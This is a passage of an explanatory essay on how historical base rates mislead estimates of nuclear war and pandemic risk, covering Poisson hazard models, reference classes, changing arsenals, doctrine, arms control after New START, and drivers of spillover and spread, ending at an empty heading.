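# Changing nuclear and pandemic hazards and the limits of historical base rates

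## What a historical base rate assumes

A historical base rate is a count of past events divided by the time in which they could have happened. It is the usual starting point for estimating how likely a rare disaster is. States have fought one war with nuclear weapons, which ended about 81 years ago, in 1945. Dividing one by 81 gives a little over 1% a year. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) made the same calculation with 72 years and got 1 in 72. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) gives about 1.4%.

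Neither group puts much trust in the result, partly because in 1945 the United States had the only nuclear bombs and no retaliation to fear. But the calculation also depends on more general assumptions, which matter just as much for pandemics or reactor accidents. Applying it to next year assumes that the count includes the right events, that events occur independently, and that neither their rate nor their typical size has changed.

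### Which events go into the count

A base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Baum and colleagues define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. Their definition includes the Second World War but excludes terrorism, accidents and unauthorized detonations unless these set off a war between states. Someone who worries mainly about war between nuclear powers might prefer a narrower class, nuclear attacks on a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. No such attack has happened, so the base rate is zero with this class, compared with 1.2% a year under Baum and colleagues' definition.

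This is a case of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes how the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies the event. Philosophers usually see this as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues that the other main accounts have their own versions of it, including the subjectivist account, which treats probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster therefore does not avoid the problem by calling a probability a personal judgment.

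Small counts would leave the rate uncertain even if everyone agreed on the reference class and nothing had changed since 1945. One event in 81 years is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with true rates from about 0.03% to about 7% a year. For the class with no events, the count gives only an upper limit, which is roughly 4% a year if counting starts with the first Soviet test in 1949, though that starting date is open to dispute.

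### From a past frequency to a present hazard

People usually want to know the hazard rate (λ), the expected number of events in a given year under that year's conditions. A base rate is an average over past years, so it can be far from the hazard rate for a particular year. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with baseball. By early 2018 the Cleveland Indians had won two World Series in 114 years, a base rate of 1.8% a year. Oddsmakers knew the team was good that year and gave it a one-in-six chance of winning.

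To turn a rate into a probability, estimators mostly use a Poisson process, the standard model of events that arrive independently at a given rate. In its simplest form the rate is constant, and the probability of at least one event in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

The formula comes from dividing the t years into many short slices. The chance of no event in a slice is 1 minus λ times the length of the slice, and multiplying these chances together gives exp(−λt), the chance of no event in t years. Multiplying them requires the slices to be independent, and using the same λ in every slice requires a constant rate.

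If λ is 0.01 per year, the probability of an event is 1% over one year, 9.5% over ten years and 63% over a century. Because the period matters so much, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" without a length of time. The average wait for an event is 1/λ, but the chance that it has happened passes one half sooner, at about 0.69/λ. The physicist David Gross, interviewed in Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), compared nuclear war to the decay of a radioactive atom, put the risk at 2% a year and derived a "mean lifetime" of about 35 years for today's children. At that rate, the mean wait is actually 50 years, and 35 years is when the chance of a war reaches one half.

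*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives the constant-rate model some support as a description of war in general, finding that the armed conflicts with the largest death tolls since 1500 fit it well. It is more doubtful that nuclear crises are independent. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) compares human interactions to loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next. On this view, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. The same article quotes the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Under the formula, even a 99% chance over ten years would require a λ of about 0.46 a year.

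### When the rate changes

A process is stationary if its hazard rate and its pattern of severity stay the same over time, and non-stationary if either changes. A changing rate does not spoil the formula. One replaces λt with the sum of the yearly rates:

P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₜ))

Only the sum of the yearly hazards matters for the past, which creates a problem for base rates. Three invented histories, each 80 years long, illustrate this.

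| Yearly rate | Expected events in 80 years | Chance of at least one | Rate now | Chance in the next 10 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 0.8 | 55% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% for 40 years, then 1.5% for 40 | 0.8 | 55% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1.5% for 40 years, then 0.5% for 40 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The expected count is the same in all three histories, but the present rate is three times as high in the second as in the third. The date of an event is weak evidence about which history is correct. If exactly one event occurred, the chance that it fell in the first 40 years would be 25% under the rising history and 75% under the falling one. A single early event therefore favors the falling history by three to one.

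A change in the rate of events is easier to detect when there are many of them. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) examines incidents and accidents at nuclear power stations from 1970 to 2014, relative to the number of plants operating each year. The number of plants measures exposure, or how much opportunity there is for an event to occur. The rate per plant fell over the period, so a running average overstates the recent rate. As an alternative, the study uses a Poisson model in which the rate changes by a constant proportion each year. The choice of period still matters, since the decline after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is not statistically significant.

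A long period without nuclear war is also limited as evidence. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, rejects an estimate of a 10% annual chance of nuclear war because the chance of getting through 60 years without one would then be less than 1 in 500. That argument is good for the average risk over those 60 years but weak for the most recent few, because even at 10% a year, five years would pass without a war 59% of the time. Baum and colleagues add that a large enough nuclear war might leave few people to observe the record, so the absence of such a war from it is weaker reassurance than it seems.

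Hellman calls the past yearly probability "highly time-varying", with a peak during the Cuban missile crisis. He defends a constant rate for the future by arguing that nobody can tell when the next such episode will come, so a constant may be the only model available. This seems reasonable as long as crises remain about as frequent and as dangerous as before. Temporary ups and downs would then average out, but a lasting trend would not. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman limits his estimate to the coming year because, he argues, major events would change the risk over a much longer span.

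### Whether war is certain in the end

If the rate λ is constant, however small, the probability of avoiding war, exp(−λt), approaches zero over time. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, includes the necessary qualification that even a very low yearly likelihood leads to near certainty if it is "nondecreasing". Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, similarly calls catastrophe inevitable in the long run "if nothing is done".

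Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out what follows if something is done. Their model has a starting probability and a yearly reduction factor. Suppose that the probability of war is p in the first year and falls by a constant proportion r every year after that. The yearly values are p, p(1 − r), p(1 − r)² and so on, and although the series never ends, its sum is finite: p/r. Treating these small yearly probabilities as rates and putting the sum into the formula gives

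eventual probability ≈ 1 − exp(−p/r)

If the yearly probability p starts at 1% and declines at a rate r of 2% a year, the sum of the yearly probabilities is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The probability that a nuclear war ever happens is then about 39%, which leaves a 61% chance that none ever does, even though the yearly probability never reaches zero. Other rates of decline from the same 1% start give quite different long-run probabilities.

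| Yearly fall in the probability | Sum of all future rates | War within 100 years | War ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 47% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 35% | 39% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 18% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |

The Strategist quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, that matches the last row. A 1% annual risk that falls each year to 80% of its previous level adds up to 5% over all time. Avenhaus and colleagues stress the importance of the reduction factor, but in the approximation above, halving p reduces the total risk exactly as much as doubling r. The two differ at the extreme, because with no reduction, even a tiny starting probability makes the event certain eventually.

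The reduction also has to keep going. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the eventual probability of war returns to 1 if the reduction proportion itself decreases at a constant rate. If the yearly fall begins at 2%, for example, and each year's fall is 5% smaller than the last, the probability of war levels off at about 0.67% a year. War is then eventually certain, as it is at a constant 1%. The reactor record suggests that such a leveling-off could happen in practice. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds that the rate of events may have stopped falling after Chernobyl.

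The result proves that a nonzero yearly risk does not always make war inevitable. It is much less useful as a forecast, because r, the rate at which the yearly probability falls, is an assumption. At 2% a year the probability takes about 34 years to halve, and it would be hard to tell from a record with one war in it whether that had happened.

### How often and how bad

So far λ has covered all nuclear wars alike, from a single bomb to an exchange of thousands. For catastrophe the size matters as well. A severity distribution describes how likely an event, once it occurs, is to reach each size, and the rate of events above a given size is

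λ(large) = λ × share of events that become large

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear wars start at a rate of 1% a year and that one in ten kills more than 100 million people. Catastrophes of that size then occur at a rate of 0.1% a year. If the rate of onset halves to 0.5% while the share of wars that are this deadly rises to three in ten, nuclear wars become rarer but catastrophic ones become more common, at 0.15% a year. The reverse can happen with pandemics, where outbreaks can become more common while catastrophic ones become rarer, if medicine makes each outbreak less deadly.

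Statistical studies of war often model the frequency of wars separately from their severity. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) does this for wars between states from 1823 to 2003. If both the rate of onset and the distribution of severity stay the same, its model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Baum and colleagues leave severity out of their nuclear model.

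The likelihood and severity of nuclear war may also be linked. Scouras asks whether smaller arsenals, which would limit the worst possible war, might make war more likely by weakening deterrence. If so, the same policy would reduce severity and raise likelihood, but a count of wars would reflect only the change in likelihood. The nuclear base rate also rests on a single event involving two bombs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a nuclear war between today's powers would grow into one that kills billions.

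### Counted events and arguments

Nuclear and pandemic estimates are commonly frequency-anchored, meaning they start from counts of past events. Estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have no past cases to count, so they are argument-driven, starting from reasons to expect such an event. The formulas above make it less obvious that this is a difference in kind, as critics of the AI numbers tend to see it. A count yields only the average of past rates for a chosen class, and a forecast for next year also needs an adjustment factor, a number that multiplies the past rate to fit present conditions. Gross, for example, began with a 1% estimate from twentieth-century experts and doubled it to 2% because arms control treaties had lapsed, more countries had or wanted nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed Russia was at war in Europe. Those may be good reasons, but no count of past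 wars yields the factor of two. Unless the historical record can determine such factors, nuclear and pandemic estimates are also partly argument-driven, to an extent that is still unknown.

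## How the nuclear hazard has changed since 1945

Judging an adjustment factor such as Gross's doubling requires knowing how far conditions have moved since 1945 and which part of the hazard each change affects. Three parts matter for a catastrophe:

λ(catastrophe) = crises per year × chance that a crisis turns nuclear × share of nuclear wars that become catastrophic

Here, "crisis" includes standoffs, conventional wars and serious false alarms. One change can raise one of these numbers and lower another, and several changes since 1945 have probably done both.

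### Inclination and threshold

Baum and colleagues offer a simple model of how nuclear war starts. At any moment, a state's leaders have some inclination to launch a nuclear attack, and they act if it crosses a threshold. Tension with other states is perhaps the main influence on inclination, but a false alarm can also raise it, sometimes on one side only, so that the other side sees no crisis. The threshold depends on leaders' attitudes, the strength of the international norm against nuclear use and the weapons available. A hawkish president will tend to have a lower threshold than a dovish one, but war could still be more likely under the dovish president if foreign aggression raised the inclination far enough.

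Nobody can observe the inclination or the threshold directly, so the model represents each with a probability distribution. The chance of war is the chance that the inclination exceeds the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inclination averages 0 and the threshold averages 4, and that each independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Threshold averages 4 | Threshold averages 3.5 |
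|---|---|---|
| Calm (inclination averages 0) | 0.23% | 0.67% |
| Crisis (inclination averages 2) | 7.9% | 14% |

The crisis multiplies the chance of war by more than thirty. Lowering the threshold by an eighth nearly triples the chance in calm times and nearly doubles it in a crisis. Small shifts that nobody can measure may therefore greatly change the chance of war.

Even past cases are hard to rank by how close they came to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis, US forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Some accounts say that its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Other accounts say the submarine never came close to firing.

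### Why 1945 is a poor guide

In August 1945 the inclination to use nuclear weapons was high and the threshold for using them was low. The United States was already fighting the largest war in history, no other state had the bomb, and no norm against using it had formed. Baum and colleagues add that the weapons were invented during the war, which cannot happen again, and that the United Nations has since been founded and the violent regimes in Germany, Italy and Japan no longer exist.

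The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Since then, a leader planning to attack another nuclear power has had to consider nuclear retaliation, which President Truman did not have to do in 1945. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki therefore provide almost no evidence of how often leaders would accept that risk.

The atomic bombings of 1945 are better evidence about wars in which only one side has nuclear weapons than about wars between nuclear powers. Russia's war in Ukraine is of the first kind, although Ukraine has nuclear-armed supporters. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in almost five years of full-scale fighting, which suggests that the threshold for using one is higher now than in 1945, even when the country attacked cannot retaliate in kind.

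### Fewer warheads

The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1945. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83%, to about 12,187, with most of the decline in the 1990s.

The total includes about 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The number of usable warheads, which excludes these, has begun to rise. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that states had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year before. Much of that increase comes from a revised estimate for Russia, but China, India and North Korea also added warheads.

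The number of warheads mainly affects how bad a war could be. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Tegmark (2015) describes the world's arsenals as a machine with two knobs, one for its explosive power and one for the probability that it goes off in a given year. Explosive power and probability have not always changed together. Hellman puts the peak in yearly probability at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the number of warheads peaked 24 years later. Both fell after 1990, probably because relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, which made war less likely and also made the cuts possible. Tegmark thought the probability might have risen considerably again by 2015, without any matching growth in arsenals.

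A state with a hundred warheads can start a nuclear war as easily as a state with ten thousand. Arsenal size affects the chance of war only indirectly. For instance, cuts might make war more likely by weakening deterrence, a possibility Scouras raises, or by leaving a force so small that an enemy could hope to destroy it in one strike.

Severity may not fall in proportion to the number of warheads either. Tegmark cites a 2007 climate simulation in which a full-scale war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. Much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China is about 20°C colder for the first two summers, and still about half that much colder a decade later. Tegmark argues that 200 weapons are enough, or more than enough, to cause a catastrophic cold spell. Today's usable stockpile is almost fifty times as large.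 If he is right, the 83% cut since 1986 has limited the worst case much less than its size suggests. The climate estimates are uncertain, however, because they depend on how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

### More nuclear states

The number of nuclear-armed states grew from one in 1945 to five in 1964 and nine today. Kristensen and Korda give these dates and stockpiles:

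| State | First nuclear test | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 90 |

As more states acquire nuclear weapons, more pairs of states could fight a nuclear war and more disputes could become nuclear crises. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether this spread would also lead to more nuclear wars. Waltz argued that leaders avoid serious war when they face even a modest chance of nuclear retaliation, so a slow spread of the weapons would make war rarer. Baum and colleagues summarize his position as holding that the probability of nuclear war is near zero. Sagan replied that the organizations that handle the weapons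 are fallible. Accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation can start a war that no leader would have chosen, and each new nuclear state adds another organization that can make such mistakes.

The two arguments concern different routes to war. Baum and colleagues distinguish wars that a state starts deliberately from wars that it starts because it wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. Waltz's argument is strongest for deliberate wars and barely applies to mistaken ones, in which the state thinks deterrence has already failed. Even if Waltz is right that deliberate attacks become rarer, the total number of attacks could still rise if mistaken ones become common enough.

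Most of the evidence about newer nuclear powers comes from India and Pakistan, and both sides of the debate over proliferation can cite it. The two countries fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after Pakistan's first nuclear test. They fought again in May 2025, in what Kristensen and Korda call their most significant armed conflict in decades. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, as Waltz would expect. But having nuclear weapons did not prevent either conflict, and Kristensen and Korda think the 2025 clash made rapid, unexpected escalation a lasting concern.

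In 2025, Ukrainian drones also damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, which are part of its nuclear forces. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the threshold for nuclear use is high. Even if each episode had carried a one-in-three chance of a nuclear response, there would have been a 44% chance that neither led to one.

The count of nine also leaves out states that rely on another country's nuclear weapons. Belarus's president said in December 2024 that the country held dozens of Russian warheads, though public images had not confirmed this by January 2026. In July 2025 France and Britain agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe. After Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact that September, Pakistan's defense minister made conflicting statements about whether it covered nuclear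 weapons. These arrangements may deter attacks on the protected state, but they also give a nuclear power a stake in more disputes.

Technology could change the number of nuclear states again. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could replace some of the scarce expertise needed to build a bomb in secret. It could also help inspectors find hidden programs, by searching satellite images and trade records for example. They model the balance as

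RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the ability to hide a program, D is the ability to detect one and RAI stands for "relative advantage index". They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives detection a lead of 30 points. In their scenarios P grows along a smooth curve, driven by commercial AI, while D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. Hiding could then overtake detection between steps. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to represent a rough consensus and present the index as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. It gives a reason to expect more nuclear states but no rate at which they will appear.

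### Alert levels, doctrine and early warning

The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Baum and colleagues explain that high alert is supposed to make a deliberate attack less likely by strengthening deterrence, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. The better alert level depends on which danger is larger, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

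Countries keep nuclear missiles on high alert mainly because they fear losing them on the ground. Tegmark argues that deterrence was more stable when missiles were accurate enough to hit a city but not a silo, because a first strike would have left the enemy's missiles intact. Better navigation has since made silos vulnerable. Missiles from a submarine near the coast can reach most of them in 7 to 13 minutes, and a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. These changes raise the chance that a crisis turns nuclear, because a leader who waits to launch may lose the missiles.

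China is moving toward this kind of posture. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so a false alarm could hardly have led to an immediate launch. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that China may have about 34 warheads with operational forces, up from 24 a year earlier, though they call the figure very uncertain. The US Defense Department reports that China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then check the detection. With this system, China could probably launch its missiles before incoming warheads exploded.

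A false alarm is less likely to trigger a launch if two independent kinds of sensor must agree than if one is enough. But China's new system still creates a risk of mistaken launch that barely existed under its old practice. It may also discourage a surprise attack, because an attacker could no longer count on destroying the missiles in their silos.

Official doctrine has changed less clearly. China reaffirmed in a November 2025 white paper that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024, and Kristensen and Korda read the new wording as widening the range of situations in which it could use nuclear weapons. The United States published no nuclear posture review in 2025. Governments write doctrine partly to influence their adversaries, so a change in wording is weak evidence of what a leader would do in a crisis.

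### Computers and AI in command systems

Experts disagree about whether more automation will produce more or fewer false alarms. Those who expect fewer argue that machines do not get tired or panic, and that software can combine data from many sensors faster than a duty officer. Tegmark accepts that computers may become better than people at following protocol, but sees that as a danger. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an American missile attack and broke protocol by deciding not to pass it on. Tegmark writes that a computer would have followed the rules. He also worries about software bugs, about systems whose conclusions nobody can question, and about leaders who feel less inhibited delegating the decision than giving the order themselves.

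The disagreement is partly about what causes the errors. Automation should help if most of them come from people misreading good data or breaking sound rules, but if the worst ones come from situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, it removes the person who might have noticed the problem.

Fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean less risk, because people may trust a system more when it is rarely wrong. As an invented example, suppose one serious false alarm occurs each year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch, which makes the yearly risk 0.01%. If a better system cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but commanders trust it enough that the chance of a launch rises to 1 in 500 per alarm, the yearly risk doubles to 0.02%. With a small enough increase in trust, the better system would reduce the risk.

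Many nuclear command systems already use AI, according to Kristensen and Korda, although most details are secret. They assume that it is mainly used for support tasks such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. If so, AI has probably had little direct effect on launch decisions so far. Past false alarms came from older systems, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if AI had a more direct effect.

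### Low-yield and dual-capable weapons

The bombs of 1945 each had a yield of around 20 kilotons or less. By 1961 the Soviet Union had tested one of 50 megatons, thousands of times as powerful. Some newer weapons allow smaller explosions. In 2019 the United States began deploying an 8-kiloton warhead on its submarines, where the most common type has a yield of 90 kilotons. SIPRI counts about 25 of these smaller warheads. The new American B61-12 bomb can be set to yields from 0.3 to 50 kilotons. Its guided tail makes it accurate enough to use the lower settings, which produce less fallout.

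A smaller weapon kills fewer people if a war stops after the first use. But Baum and colleagues note that low-yield weapons may lower the threshold for nuclear use, since a leader might find a limited strike easier to order. Supporters usually answer that these weapons deter an enemy from making a limited strike of its own. The net effect on expected deaths depends heavily on how likely a small nuclear strike is to lead to a large exchange, and no nuclear power has ever made such a strike on another.

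Baum and colleagues suggest that precise conventional weapons may raise the threshold for nuclear use by giving leaders a non-nuclear way to hit distant targets. But an enemy may not be able to tell in time whether an incoming missile is nuclear. Tegmark cites an American plan to put conventional warheads on 2 of a Trident submarine's 24 missiles. These would look the same in flight as the nuclear ones. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia now all have missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and Russia has fired one of them, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with a conventional payload.

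### Missile defense

A missile defense that worked would reduce deaths, but that protection can also make a first strike more tempting. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after being struck first. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting each side to two missile defense sites, which they soon cut to one. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and now plans a much larger system, Golden Dome, with weapons in space. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls a shield of this kind "fundamentally incompatible" with the idea that each side accepts its own vulnerability.

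Rivals tend to respond to missile defenses by building weapons that can get through them. Multiple warheads serve partly to overwhelm defenses, and China has tested a glide vehicle that can approach from unexpected directions. Such responses could cancel out the lives that defenses would save and leave both sides with larger forces. It is hard to say how far this has already happened, because states expand their arsenals for many reasons.

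### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, came into force in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States then did the same. US government reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

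New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding cap on their nuclear arsenals for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year. The United States never formally answered, and President Trump rejected the offer on the day the treaty ended, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

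Both countries can now move warheads from storage onto missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists has worked out how far this could go:

- **US land-based missiles:** all 400 carry one warhead each, but about half could carry three, which would make 800 in total.
- **US submarines:** they could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads, over many months.
- **US bombers:** up to 800 weapons are available, and crews could load hundreds of them within days or weeks.
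- **Russian forces:** land-based missiles could take about 400 more warheads and submarines 200 to 300 more, and bombers could also take hundreds.

If both sides loaded as many stored warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely. Loading stored warheads would increase the number each side could fire at short notice, and so the possible scale of a war in its first hours. It would not increase the world total, which is another reason that total is a poor measure of danger.

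The treaty also affected the chance of war, through inspections, data exchanges and a regular channel for talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, warns that losing these encourages each side to plan for the worst and makes misunderstandings more likely. This effect is harder to measure than warhead numbers, and much of it came before the treaty expired, since data exchanges had stopped in 2023. Some analysts think larger deployments would be an improvement. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads.

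Talks on a replacement were slow to start. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described Washington as unwilling to hold a dialogue under current conditions. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On November 19, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Croucher (2026), in *Trump,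 Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed the same view of nuclear war 41 years earlier. The world's arsenals were still growing when they made that statement, and deep cuts came later. The new declaration limits no weapons, so it could lower the hazard only by easing tension or strengthening the norm against nuclear use, and counting warheads would not measure either effect.

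## How the pandemic hazard has changed

Nuclear war requires somebody to launch a weapon, but a natural pandemic starts without anyone choosing it. How often that happens, and how many people die, depends on how people farm, settle, travel and treat the sick. All of this has changed since the influenza pandemic of 1918, and far more since the Black Death of the fourteenth century. Baker, Mahmud and colleagues, in *Infectious disease in an era of global change*, trace a new infection from its first appearance in people through local spread to its movement across borders. Adding deaths at the end gives a chain similar to the one for nuclear war:

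expected deaths per year = spillovers per year × chance that a spillover becomes a pandemic × people infected in a pandemic × deaths per infection

A spillover occurs when a pathogen passes from an animal to a person. The first two terms determine how often natural pandemics occur, and the last two determine how deadly they are.

### Contact with animals

Between 60 and 80% of newly emerging infections come from animals, according to *Urbanization and Disease Emergence*. There are now far more people and farm animals than there used to be. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that the human population grew from about 600 million in 1700 to more than 8 billion in 2023. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming puts the number of animals used for meat at 7.7 billion in 1961 and more than 72 billion in 2018. Most of them are chickens, so the weight of meat rose much less than the number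 of animals. Food Business MEA's *Chicken consumption rises as poultry becomes fastest-growing global meat* gives the world's meat supply as 25 kilograms per person in 1961 and 47 in 2022. Farming, building and the clearing or breaking up of forests have also altered about a third of the world's land since the 1960s, according to *Pathogens and planetary change*.

The ninefold increase in farm animals since 1961 does not mean that spillovers are nine times as common. *Assessing the risk of diseases with epidemic and pandemic potential* finds a higher risk of human outbreaks where livestock are denser, but above a certain density the risk levels off and becomes harder to predict. It explains that farm management, biosecurity and the movement of animals also matter. It also finds a higher risk where land use changes more often. However, *Fire-Driven Land Cover Change and Zoonotic Disease Risk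 in African Landscapes* (Koren, 2025) describes tests of the link between deforestation and disease as limited, partly because the disease data are sparse.

Stephens (2021) compared the 100 largest outbreaks in a set of 4,463 with 200 others chosen at random. The large outbreaks tended to have more causes, including dense populations, unusual weather and contaminated water. Comparisons like these can show which conditions accompany outbreaks, but not how much the global spillover rate has risen. Stephens also warns that press freedom and the quality of surveillance bias the data, since an outbreak enters the data only if a country detects and reports it.

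Researchers can disagree about the cause of even a well-studied outbreak. In 1999 the Nipah virus, which bats carry, caused a severe outbreak among pig farmers in Malaysia. Baker and colleagues describe a hypothesis that it resulted from the expansion of pig farms into bat habitat, the crowding of pigs on those farms and the trade in pigs. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, point out that the first affected farm also grew mangoes, which would have attracted fruit bats from a considerable distance. If the mangoes were the main cause, protecting the nearby forest might have made little difference.

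Bell and colleagues followed the citations behind several confident statements that spillovers are increasing and found that the cited papers often did not support them. One article treated the rate at which scientists discovered viruses as the rate at which viruses entered people. They also note that plague and yellow fever cause much less harm than they once did, even though the human population has grown enormously. This is a good reason not to assume that more contact always means more disease, but it does not show that spillovers have stayed constant. Researchers have measured the growth in people, animals and altered land well, but they have mostly inferred its effect on the global spillover rate.

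### Cities and flights

Once a pathogen can pass between people, its spread depends partly on where they live. Cities held 20% of the world's population in 1950 (roughly 0.5 billion people) and 45% in 2025 (3.7 billion), according to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025*. The number of cities with at least 10 million inhabitants rose from 8 in 1975 to 33 in 2025.

However, cities have become about a third less dense on average, as built-up land per person increased from 43 to 63 square meters over the same 50 years. A respiratory infection could still spread easily in crowded, poor districts. Baker and colleagues report that influenza outbreaks last longer in larger and denser urban areas. They also report that city growth has helped the mosquitoes that carry dengue and Zika, but may have reduced malaria, because the mosquitoes that carry it prefer the countryside.

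Air travel has clearly grown. Airlines carried just under 2 billion passengers in 2000 and more than 4 billion in 2019, according to Baker and colleagues. After collapsing during COVID-19, the total reached about 5 billion in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Prospect's *We live in the age of the pandemic* (2019) reported that almost every city in Africa, Asia and Europe was within 18 hours of every other. Most infections take longer than that to cause symptoms, so a traveler can arrive before feeling ill. On a sea voyage of several weeks, an outbreak would often become obvious or end before the ship reached port.

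Researchers have measured how flights affect how fast diseases spread. After September 11, 2001, the United States grounded its flights, and influenza arrived late that season. Baker and colleagues cite a finding that the virus took 60% longer than usual to spread across the country. Genetic studies have shown that air travelers brought the COVID-19 virus into Brazil, northern California and the Middle East many separate times.

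It is less certain that flights make pandemics more frequent. The 1918 influenza reached most of the world within months without passenger airlines, and fewer flights in 2001 delayed influenza but did not prevent it. Frequent travel might even help by spreading mild strains that leave people partly immune to deadlier related ones. The projected effect of travel also depends on how a pandemic is defined, as Singer, Thompson and Bonsall (2021) found in *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* when they ran one model of disease spread with several definitions.

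Faster travel alone can still increase deaths, because it takes time to respond to an outbreak. If infections double every five days, an outbreak that arrives 30 days earlier has 64 times as many cases on a given date. Faster travel therefore offsets some of the benefit of faster vaccines.

### Medicine and public health

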